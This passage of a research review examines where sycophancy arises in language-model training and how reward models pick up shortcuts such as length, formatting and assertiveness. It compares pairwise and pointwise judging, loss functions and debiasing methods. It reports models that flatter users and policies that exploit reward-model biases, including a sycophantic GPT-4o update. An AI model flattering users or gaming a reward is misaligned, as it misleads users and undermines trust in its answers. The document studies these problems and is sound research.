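Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that optimisation can also amplify a property that judges did not favour if it regularly accompanies better answers. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, based on more than 100,000 human comparisons, reports that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1 but that the pooled signal still teaches sycophancy.

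### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy rises sharply during preference training, as it should if that stage were the main source. The paper examined three open model families whose developers had released a version from every stage of training. It measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, agrees with a user's stated opinions, and protects a user's self-image when giving advice.

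After fine-tuning on example answers but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was 0.3 points. The largest rise after fine-tuning, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came in one model's later round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses answers that can be checked.

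These families used DPO or a related method, APO, so the result is evidence against the idea that contrastive training of a policy reliably produces sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about policies trained against a separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a policy trained that way than in its fine-tuned predecessor.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and faced the same measurement problem as with skew. A suggestion changes a model's answer only if its effect is larger than the correct answer's initial lead, so a more confident model changes its answer less often even when the suggestion moves it just as much. They therefore measured the shift in the log-odds as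 well as the changed answers.

Every base model already shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answer when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version dropped its answer more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally certain. Later training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference training, so this finding alone doesn't show that preferences are the cause.

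By contrast, the base models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. Yang and colleagues escalated their objections to include justifications and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues objected without giving a reason. Base models may give in mainly to arguments, and later training may teach models to give in to disagreement alone.

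## Do ratings of single answers produce fewer shortcuts than comparisons?

Developers who suspect that comparisons cause shortcuts can ask judges to rate answers one at a time, or train the reward model with a loss that predicts ratings. Only changing the loss tests the strong hypothesis directly, but changing how answers are judged can show whether comparing them biases the labels.

### The same judges, asked in two ways

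In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open language models as judges. In pairwise mode, the judge picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results. In pointwise mode, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7.

The main experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded which one the judge preferred. Another language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or sycophantic, and was instructed not to change the facts, figures or errors. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped, meaning that the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

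| Judge | Assertive: pairwise | Assertive: scores | Wordy: pairwise | Wordy: scores | Sycophantic: pairwise | Sycophantic: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 33.3 | 9.5 | 31.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 42.5 | 7.0 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 32.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 41.0 | 11.0 | 35.5 | 9.0 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 25.5 | 8.5 | 35.2 | 8.0 | 36.0 | 10.2 |

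On average, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with about 9% of verdicts based on scores. The larger judges were not clearly more resistant than the smaller ones. In a related test, the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. These chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on scores.

This may partly explain why the chatbots in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, which saw both answers side by side, favoured agreeable answers so much more than the reward models did. But the "sycophantic" rewrites were only more polite, accommodating and encouraging. They did not endorse a user's mistake, so the experiment tested a flattering tone, not agreement with false beliefs. The instructions for wordiness asked for dense, technical prose, which involves jargon as much as length. Some verdicts may also have flipped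 just because the wording changed, and a rewrite that kept the style the same would show how many.

### How much of the gap comes from ties?

Scores might seem more robust than they are because rounding to whole numbers hides small changes. Suppose a judge's underlying estimate is 5.7 for the winning answer and 5.4 for the losing one, and that giving the losing answer an assertive tone adds half a point whether the judge is scoring or comparing. In a direct comparison, the losing answer now leads by 5.9 to 5.7 and the verdict flips. With whole-number scores, the answers start at 6 and 5 and end tied at 6. The losing answer's score would have to rise from 5 to at least 7 for it to win. The same bias could therefore reverse many direct comparisons but hardly any rankings based on scores.

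This may not have happened on MT-Bench. Tripathi and colleagues describe each score as an average of the seven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. Such averages would almost never be equal, yet the paper reports many identical scores, so the researchers presumably rounded the averages at some point. If they counted flips before rounding, coarse scores can't explain the low figure.

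The ties come from a second dataset, in which each prompt included three formatting instructions that a program could check. The researchers compared answers that followed all three but differed in style, and told the judges to consider only the instructions, so a tie was the right verdict. The judges could declare a tie but did so in just 2.4% to 7.3% of comparisons. When they rated each answer on its own, 84.6% to 93.2% of the pairs received identical scores. Scoring clearly did better here, but two answers that follow every instruction should both score near the top of the scale, where ties are likely.

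Another test on this dataset gives stronger evidence that the judges behaved differently when comparing answers than when scoring them. The researchers paired an answer that followed all the instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, then made the worse answer more assertive. When the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, the two larger judges' pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while their accuracy based on scores hardly changed.

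Rounding can't produce that result. If the assertive tone had raised the judge's estimate of the worse answer above that of the better one, rounding would have left either a tie or the wrong order, and accuracy based on scores would have fallen too. So the tone must have counted for less, relative to the instructions, when the judge saw one answer at a time. Coarse scores may explain some of the gap between 35% and 9%, but not all of it. This test covered only assertiveness, on a task with unusually clear rules.

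### Unstable comparisons and noisy scores

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined how often AI judges contradict themselves. For each of 29 questions, two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two good answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. On 28% of the questions, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority. Yet the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate differences that are tiny or don't exist.

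The differences could still be real despite the scores. The paper's significance test checks whether one chatbot's answers scored higher than the other's across all the questions, so real differences in opposite directions would cancel out. A judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12, and a gap of 0.36 is three times that. Both sets of answers also averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher.

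Single scores were also noisy, with random variation between repeated scores of the same answer making up 44.7% of their total variance. If one answer is really 0.3 points better than another, scoring each answer once would put it ahead only about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. A single comparison agreed with the judge's majority about 86% of the time. Comparisons can therefore be more repeatable than scores and still be more easily swayed by style. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not a shared bias.

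The study is small, and both judges come from one company. Its other results suggest that whether to use scores or comparisons is one of several choices that matter. For example, rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is often cited as evidence that ratings and comparisons measure different things. The researchers had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo rate answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, on a seven-point scale. They separately collected comparisons of the same answers and checked whether the two methods gave the same result. The table shows the results as percentages of all pairs.

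| Ratings and comparisons | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same verdict | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| Disagreed because only one gave a tie | 49.1 | 45.0 |
| Picked opposite winners | 8.9 | 14.2 |

The paper's headline result is that the two methods disagree nearly 60% of the time, but most of those cases involve a tie. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in 38% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people. Those rates are still high, but people agreed with each other's comparisons only 62.7% of the time (counting a tie from just one of them as half an agreement), so many of the reversals could have occurred even without a change of method.

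The study also provides little evidence that comparison favours style. In one of its examples, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while people who rated them marked it down for its density. The abstract describes the opposite case. Across the dataset, answers that won comparisons were not longer than those that lost, whether the judge was a person or GPT-3.5-Turbo. However, the answers could be at most 128 tokens long, which limited how much padding they could contain.

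Ratings of single answers can reward flattery too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it conspicuously sycophantic, and the training for that update reportedly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users. Users give this feedback on one answer at a time, and those who enjoy flattery can give a flattering answer a thumbs up. Because a chatbot's training combines many signals, it's unclear from this case how much of the sycophancy came from this feedback. But the case is a reason to doubt that avoiding comparisons is enough to prevent the problem.

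### How the judgements reach the reward model

A standard reward model scores each answer alone, so a more assertive alternative can't directly affect an answer's score, even though it distracted the judges. The effect reaches the reward model only through the labels, and training on the same labels with a different loss could pass it on just as well.

The loss can still matter because of how researchers treat ties. The Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, so they usually discard pairs without one, which removes the evidence that a feature usually makes no difference. Bansal and colleagues did this, and the dataset discussed below also leaves out pairs with no clear preference.

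In this example, judges rate 100 pairs of equally good answers, and only one answer in each pair is assertive. They rate both answers equally in 88 pairs, the assertive answer one point higher in 8, and the assertive answer one point lower in 4. In other pairs, only one answer follows the user's instructions. That answer gets the higher rating 95% of the time, by an average of 2 points, and never ties. The table shows how much each property adds to an answer's score from a model that fits these judgements perfectly.

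| Training method | Assertiveness | Following instructions | Assertiveness as a share of following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the ratings | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2% |
| Bradley-Terry, ties discarded | 0.69 | 2.94 | 24% |
| Bradley-Terry, each tie counted as half a win for both | 0.08 | 2.94 | 3% |

(The first row is in rating points and the others are in log-odds, so only the last column allows a comparison between rows.)

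With the ties discarded, assertive answers win 8 of the 12 remaining pairs, which looks like a real preference. The judges are the same, but discarding the ties raises the weight the reward model gives to assertiveness, relative to following instructions, about tenfold. Ordinary pairwise training could exaggerate a bias in this way. The exaggeration comes from discarding the ties rather than from comparing answers, because the same pairwise loss gives nearly the same result as the ratings when the ties are included.

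### Training on the same answers with different losses

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model to predict ratings and another on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. When people compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the rating model and 45.1% with the comparison model. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were almost equal, at 5 points for the rating model and 4.3 for the comparison model. Each reward model looked better when the evaluation used the kind of judgement it was trained on.

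That experiment changed both the judgements and the loss. But the researchers saw the same inconsistency after converting the ratings into pairs, which suggests the kind of judgement mattered more than the loss.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made a more careful comparison. Human annotators rated two answers to each prompt for helpfulness and other qualities. They then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers used these judgements to train versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression model learned to predict the helpfulness rating by minimising the squared error. The others learned from the preferences, using either the usual Bradley-Terry loss or one of two variants. The margin variant asks for a larger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled variant is

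$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)
$$

where $m$ is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Usual Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
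| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

On Chat-Hard, the category closest to a test of style bias, regression beat the usual Bradley-Terry loss by 3.9 points, as the strong hypothesis predicts. But that is only about 18 of 456 pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, which makes small differences somewhat less certain.

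The scaled loss removed most of the regression model's advantage while still comparing answers. Under the guidelines, annotators were to choose "slightly better" only when both answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, leaving minor differences such as clarity and formatting. If only one answer was correct, they were to record a strong preference. The usual loss gives a win for neater formatting the same weight as a win for correctness, while the scaled loss gives the win for correctness three times as much. The usual loss may therefore have done worse because it ignores the strength of the preferences, not because it compares answers.

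Comparisons also capture finer distinctions than ratings on a five-point scale. The annotators' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings, far closer agreement than in Bansal and colleagues' data. This is probably partly because annotators had just rated both answers when they compared them, and because the researchers removed outlying judgements and averaged the rest. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Given the guidelines, many of these preferences presumably concerned presentation, and some differences in presentation can become shortcuts.

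One of the paper's additional tests changes little besides the loss. Wang and colleagues converted ratings into pairs and continued training the regression model with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. Accuracy remained at 97.2% on Chat, 84.2% on Chat-Hard and 94.6% on Safety, and moved from 95.8% to 95.6% on Reasoning. If a pairwise loss made models rely more on polish, accuracy on Chat-Hard should have fallen. However, the model had already learned from the ratings, and the researchers may have selected a checkpoint at which it had barely changed.

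They also trained models that read both answers together before naming the better one. A version trained to name only the winner reached 90.0% overall and 80.0% on Chat-Hard, below the best models that score answers separately. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* identifies another weakness in models that compare two answers and write a critique before their verdict. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was flawed about 26% of the time, compared with about 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper attributes this to the fact that a choice between two options is easy to get right for the wrong reasons. A good-or-bad label on a single answer would also be easy to get right for the wrong reasons, so this weakness is not specific to comparison.

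### Classifying single answers

Sun and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the loss. They used a strong existing reward model to label pairs of answers, then added errors to the labels. They trained one small network on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and another as a classifier that took each answer separately and predicted whether it had won. Both networks used the same fixed vectors to represent the answers. Each network then picked the best of 500 answers to each new prompt, and the strong reward model scored the picks.

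The classifiers generally chose better answers than the Bradley-Terry networks, and their advantage grew as the labels became less reliable. The Bradley-Terry networks did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The results show that a reward model can be trained without a pairwise loss, but they don't show which loss leads to fewer shortcuts. If the strong reward model overvalued long answers, a network that copied this bias would have scored well.

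In some datasets, classifying single answers should make a shortcut worse. Suppose every pair contains one long and one short answer. In 80% of pairs, both answers are correct or both are wrong, equally often. In the other 20%, just one is correct. The judges' choices fit a Bradley-Terry model in which being the longer answer adds 0.62 points and being correct adds 2.20, so a correct answer beats a wrong one of the same length 90% of the time. The table shows what each method would learn from unlimited data with length and correctness as its only features.

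| Answer | Share of comparisons won | Classifier's score | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 70.9% | 0.89 | 2.82 |
| Long and wrong | 55.4% | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Short and correct | 44.6% | −0.22 | 2.20 |
| Short and wrong | 29.1% | −0.89 | 0.00 |

The classifier scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one, and the Bradley-Terry model does the reverse. The classifier learns how often each kind of answer wins, without information about the answer it was compared with. A long answer is always compared with a short one, so length has its full effect on the win rate. But a correct answer is usually compared with another correct answer, so most of the effect of correctness doesn't show up in the win rate. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this mistake because whatever the two answers share cancels out.

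Ratings would avoid it too, provided that raters gave correct answers high marks regardless of the alternative. "Training on single answers" can therefore mean either predicting ratings, which contain information that comparisons lack, or splitting comparisons into winners and losers, which discards information.

The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues both used closely matched training data, but they measured the general quality of the reward models' choices, not how much length, formatting or flattery raised the scores. Their results give no clear sign that the Bradley-Terry loss increases reliance on shortcuts, but the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect.

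### The same loss, but different reliance on wording

Razin et al. compared explicit reward models, which have a score layer, with the implicit ones used in DPO. They used the same Bradley-Terry loss, training pairs and base models for both.

In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen answers expressing agreement and four rejected ones expressing disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

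The implicit models failed so badly because their scores depend on the probabilities of particular words. Training raises the probability of the wording in the chosen answer. Since the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, this can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning. Training may therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer and raise the score of a paraphrase of the rejected one. In an explicit model, the update depends on the answers' internal vectors, which tend to be similar when the answers have similar meanings.

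The differences were smaller with realistic data. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of six language models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test material | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New answers of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same test answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Exact wording is a different kind of shortcut from length or flattery, and the implicit models did better on mathematics and programming despite relying on it. But if a reward model relies too heavily on a surface feature, the way it computes its scores is as plausible a cause as the training loss.

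## Can better pairs or a modified loss remove the shortcuts?

Attempts to remove shortcuts also provide evidence about what causes them. If a reward model stops preferring long answers when researchers change the pairs but keep the pairwise loss, the contrastive form of the loss doesn't force that preference. If the preference disappears under a modified loss, the cause is harder to identify, because a new loss can compensate for a bias that the old one did not create.

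### What a pair can teach about length

Training a reward model only on pairs of equally long answers doesn't remove a preference for length that it already has, perhaps from its base model or from earlier training. Suppose the model computes its score as $r = aq + b\ell$, where $q$ is an answer's quality and $\ell$ its length. Like any weight in the score layer, $b$ changes with each pair in proportion to the prediction error times the difference in length between the chosen and the rejected answer. If both answers have the same length, $b$ doesn't change.

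The table shows how different pairs would change $b$ in a model with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, if every difference in quality or length is one unit. The actual change in $b$ is the figure in the table multiplied by the learning rate.

| Training pair | Change in the weight on length |
|---|---|
| The better answer wins, and both are equally long | 0 |
| The better answer wins and is longer | +0.18 |
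| The better answer wins and is shorter | −0.38 |
| The answers are equally good, and the longer one wins half the time | −0.12 |

If the better answer were longer in as many pairs as it was shorter, the weight on length would go to zero. If it were shorter in every pair, the weight would go below zero and the model would learn to penalise length. Ties between equally good answers bring the weight to zero without the risk of pushing it below. *Patterning in Practice* describes a proof by Moya and others that, in a simplified model, adding such ties reduces reliance on irrelevant features without harming what the model learns about relevant ones.

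Matched pairs can still help indirectly by increasing the weight on quality, so that length decides fewer comparisons. In a real network, length and quality don't have separate weights, so training on matched pairs may also change how length affects the reward.

Comparing answers does matter in this respect. As in the earlier example about correctness, a model trained to predict ratings would still get some training on length if lengths varied between prompts.

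### Rewriting answers to the same length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, argue that repeated training on equally long answers gradually makes a reward model less sensitive to length. They built their training data as follows:

1. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, discarded the labels, and used a reference reward model to pick a winner in each pair.
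2. GPT-4o-mini rewrote one answer in several ways to match the length of the other, with instructions to keep the meaning.
3. If the reference model changed its choice in more than half of these tests, the researchers attributed its original choice to length. This happened in 47% of pairs.
4. They trained on the rewritten pairs that had changed the model's choice, using the new choice as the label. They also added pairs in which GPT-4o-mini had altered an answer's content but not its length, with the original as the chosen answer.

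The result was 412,286 pairs in which the two answers were about the same length. The training loss still compared the two answers, because it was zero once the chosen answer scored half a point higher than the other.

Kim and colleagues tested for length bias using Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred the much shorter answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50 on every test.

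| Reward model | Shorter answer preferred | RewardBench, Chat | RewardBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 24.9 | 71.8 | 48.6 |
| The same model, all weights fine-tuned | 49.3 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| The same model, only small added modules trained | 24.8 | 73.2 | 49.7 |
| Plain language model trained on the new pairs | 50.8 | 46.6 | 48.6 |

Two of these results fit the argument about matched pairs. The model with small added modules kept its length bias, but its other scores barely changed either, so it may have learned little. The plain language model, which had no earlier reward training, ended up with no clear length preference.

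Fine-tuning all the weights did remove an existing bias, which the simple model above doesn't predict. The labels may explain this. People had preferred the longer answer in every starting pair, but many new labels presumably mark a shortened version of that answer as worse. Such labels could train the model against the detail that often comes with length, even when both texts are equally long.

The unbiased models did no better than guessing on most of RewardBench, so a score near 50% on the length test may just mean that they could not tell good answers from bad ones. The rewrites may also have changed the original meaning. The classifier that checked them was trained on the same rewrites, with GPT-4o-mini's instructions as labels, and it rejected fewer than 1%.

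The policies did better than these scores would suggest. Replacing the original reward model with the fully fine-tuned one made a policy's answers 45% shorter and raised its win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat from 28.5% to 32.6%. The length-corrected win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. It's unclear how a reward model that did so poorly on RewardBench produced this improvement.

### Giving existing pairs different weights

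DynaCF, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the original pairs and labels but changes how much each pair counts. Before training, a program applies fixed rules to each chosen answer to produce several plainer versions. It removes headings, bullets and filler, replaces flattering phrases, and shortens the answer if it is much longer than the rejected one. During training, the current reward model scores these versions. The pair's weight is

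$$
w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)
$$

where $s$ is the average change in the chosen answer's lead, plus a penalty for edits that make it fall behind. If the lead is 1.5 points with the original formatting and 0.9 without it, $s$ is 0.6 and the pair gets a weight of 0.4.

Besides removing unreliable pairs, DynaCF probably gives more influence to pairs that teach the model to penalise formatting. A plain chosen answer has little formatting to strip out, so a pair in which it beats a formatted answer keeps nearly its full weight. Suppose formatted answers win 65 of 100 pairs, and DynaCF halves the weight of those 65. They then count for 32.5 and the other pairs for 35, so the formatted answer wins in only 48% of the weighted data.

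When Liu and colleagues scored the edited answers only once, before training, the reward model did worse than with ordinary training. Scores from a model that hasn't yet learned any preferences can't identify which pairs it will later fit by using a shortcut. Adding the edited answers to the training data as chosen answers also gave worse results than using them only to set the weights.

*Patterning in Practice* chooses the weights by their expected effect on a benchmark. The researchers first trained a Gemma reward model with 9 billion parameters on 74,508 Skywork pairs, using the usual loss. They then sampled slightly altered copies of its weights that still fitted the data well. If the copies with a low loss on a particular training pair also had a low loss on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on those comparisons. The expected effect,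 called the pair's susceptibility, is

$$
\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\text{benchmark loss},\; \text{loss on the pair} - \text{average training loss}\big)
$$

From these values, the researchers calculated a weight for each training pair. The weights should make the model better at hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, and worse at easy ones, where style favours the right answer. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

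The table gives RM-Bench accuracy in percent. The last column is a rough measure of style bias.

| Reward model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, usual loss | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, usual loss | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, usual loss | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
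| Gemma 2 9B, weights based on difficulty | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, weights based on difficulty and topic | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 29.4 |

All seven models learned from comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss. Changing only the weights and a few labels removed more than half of Gemma's style gap. On chat questions the gap disappeared, with 65.5% accuracy on easy comparisons and 65.9% on hard ones. The loss therefore doesn't force a model to rely on style as much as reward models usually do. It may still contribute to a lesser extent, since different data can compensate for that too.

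Removing the shortcut did not make Gemma better at judging correctness. Its accuracy on normal comparisons, where the styles match, hardly changed. With the first set of weights, accuracy on programming questions was still about 29% even on the hard comparisons. DynaCF raised accuracy on normal comparisons by 3.8 and 1.4 points, but most of the style gap remained. Liu and colleagues don't report variation between runs, so the smaller gain may be noise.

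The Gemma results may not carry over fully to other tests, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, the two sets of weights lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 4.3 points. The first set raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points for a larger one, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model. Which pairs teach a shortcut may therefore depend partly on the base model.

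The first set of weights reduced accuracy on RM-Bench's easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer beat a refusal less than half as long. The method cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, although the longer answer won for a good reason. Restoring their normal weight recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy and kept the gain on hard comparisons.

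### Changing the loss or the model

NormBT gives more weight to pairs whose answers have similar internal vectors. It improved reasoning more than it improved resistance to style cues. Other methods change what the score depends on.

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether reward models use the prompt at all. They trained six models on human preference data, then replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or an unrelated prompt. The models made the same choice as before in 85% to 92% of pairs. Their accuracy was still about 56% to 65%, while always choosing the longer answer would have been right 59.8% of the time.

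The form of the loss may contribute to reward models neglecting the prompt. Anything that adds equally to both answers' scores cancels, so using the prompt lowers the loss only if the prompt changes which answer is better. But in many pairs, one answer is better written whatever the question, which could lead a model trained on ratings to neglect the prompt too.

To reduce length bias, Cai and colleagues propose the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, which adds length instructions to the training data and teaches the reward model to separate them from the rest of the request. A 200-word answer should score well if the prompt allows 300 words and badly if it sets a limit of 100. Because the answer's length is the same either way, the model has to learn how length relates to the prompt. Cai and colleagues report that this reduced length bias, improved judgements of content and made models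 better at following length instructions. They tested judgements of content on rewritten pairs in which the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. Most of the ordinary reward models scored below 60% on these pairs.

Another approach, ODIN, which Chen and others introduced in 2024, gives the reward model one output that tracks length and another for quality that training keeps uncorrelated with length. Developers use only the quality output to train the policy. Cai and colleagues object that two outputs can make training unstable and that removing a linear correlation doesn't guarantee the quality output is independent of length. They also object that length is sometimes part of quality, as when a user asks for a short answer.

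Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on the same base model as their own method. It scored 46.3% on the test where the preferred answers are shorter, so it had largely lost the usual length preference, but it averaged 49.6% on RewardBench, no better than guessing. Training the fine-tuned model with ODIN cut the length of its answers by about half and lowered its win rate from 25.7% to 11.3%. The comparison may be unfair to ODIN, because the researchers trained its policy with different software and settings.

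PRISM, from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, deals with several shortcuts at once. For each shortcut $j$, a feature map $\Phi_j$ measures the property in an answer, using either a simple count or another language model. The loss for a pair is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRISM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 R
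$$

Here $K$ measures how similar the two answers are in the listed properties:

$$
K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(x,y_c) - \Phi_j(x,y_r)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)
$$

The $\alpha_j$ add up to one, so $K$ is 1 for answers with identical properties and close to 0 for very different ones. A matched pair therefore needs a larger lead to reach the same prediction error. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, a one-point lead gives an error of 0.50 for a matched pair but 0.27 for a very different one. This makes the model learn more from matched pairs, but for the reason given above, it can't directly remove an existing preference for length.

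The other term, $R$, adds up the squared correlations between the rewards and each listed property across a batch of answers, so the loss rises when long answers get higher scores, even if they deserve them. If the longer answers in a batch contain more correct facts, the penalty pushes the model away from the right ranking.

Ye and colleagues report that PRISM improved accuracy on unfamiliar preference data and made policies rely less on shortcuts. PRISM still compares answers, so this result also suggests that bias can be reduced while keeping a pairwise loss. But PRISM adds terms to the loss, so it is weaker evidence about the usual loss than the experiments that changed only the data.

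Developers can also correct a finished reward model. *Patterning in Practice* compares its results with those of SteerRM, which suppresses internal features linked to formatting while the model scores answers. In one Llama-based model, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by 10.3 points, lowered it on easy ones by 5.5 points and left it almost unchanged on normal ones. The model evidently still contained information about correctness after pairwise training.

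### Can removing one bias strengthen another?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward model can lead the policy to exploit a different one, which they call reward bias substitution. They model a correction as estimating how much the reward depends on a property in a fixed set of test answers, then subtracting that amount. On those answers, the measured reliance on that property drops to zero and the reliance on other properties stays the same. But the policy will produce different answers, in which the properties may be related differently.

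For example, suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 points for each standard deviation of confidence. If both properties are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, how far optimisation shifts their averages depends on the reward and on how the properties are correlated. The table shows these shifts in standard deviations, for an optimisation strength of $k = 1$, before and after the developers remove the reward for length.

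| Relation in the starting policy's answers | Length, before → after | Confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are less confident (correlation −0.5) | +0.75 → −0.25 | 0 → +0.50 |
| Length and confidence are unrelated | +1.00 → 0 | +0.50 → +0.50 |

In the first policy, the reward for length had reduced confidence because longer answers contained more hedging. Removing that reward makes the policy more confident, even though the reward for confidence has not changed. In the second policy, removing the length reward does not affect confidence.

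A benchmark such as RewardBench or RM-Bench would give the same result in both cases, because it scores a fixed set of answers that don't come from either policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They construct four starting policies for which every benchmark gives identical results, even if it has access to the true quality of its answers. After optimisation, the same correction succeeds with the first policy. With the second, it succeeds but strengthens another bias. With the third, it replaces one bias with another and doesn't improve quality. With the fourth, it lowers quality without affecting other biases.

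The theorem shows that fixed benchmarks can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that they usually mislead. *Patterning in Practice*, for example, used a fixed benchmark to detect its loss of accuracy on safety questions. A second theorem states that we can distinguish these outcomes by measuring quality and all the relevant properties in the policy's answers before and after the correction. This result follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes, and it requires a complete list of the relevant properties.

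The main experiment tested a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the policies trained with no penalty and with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
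| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
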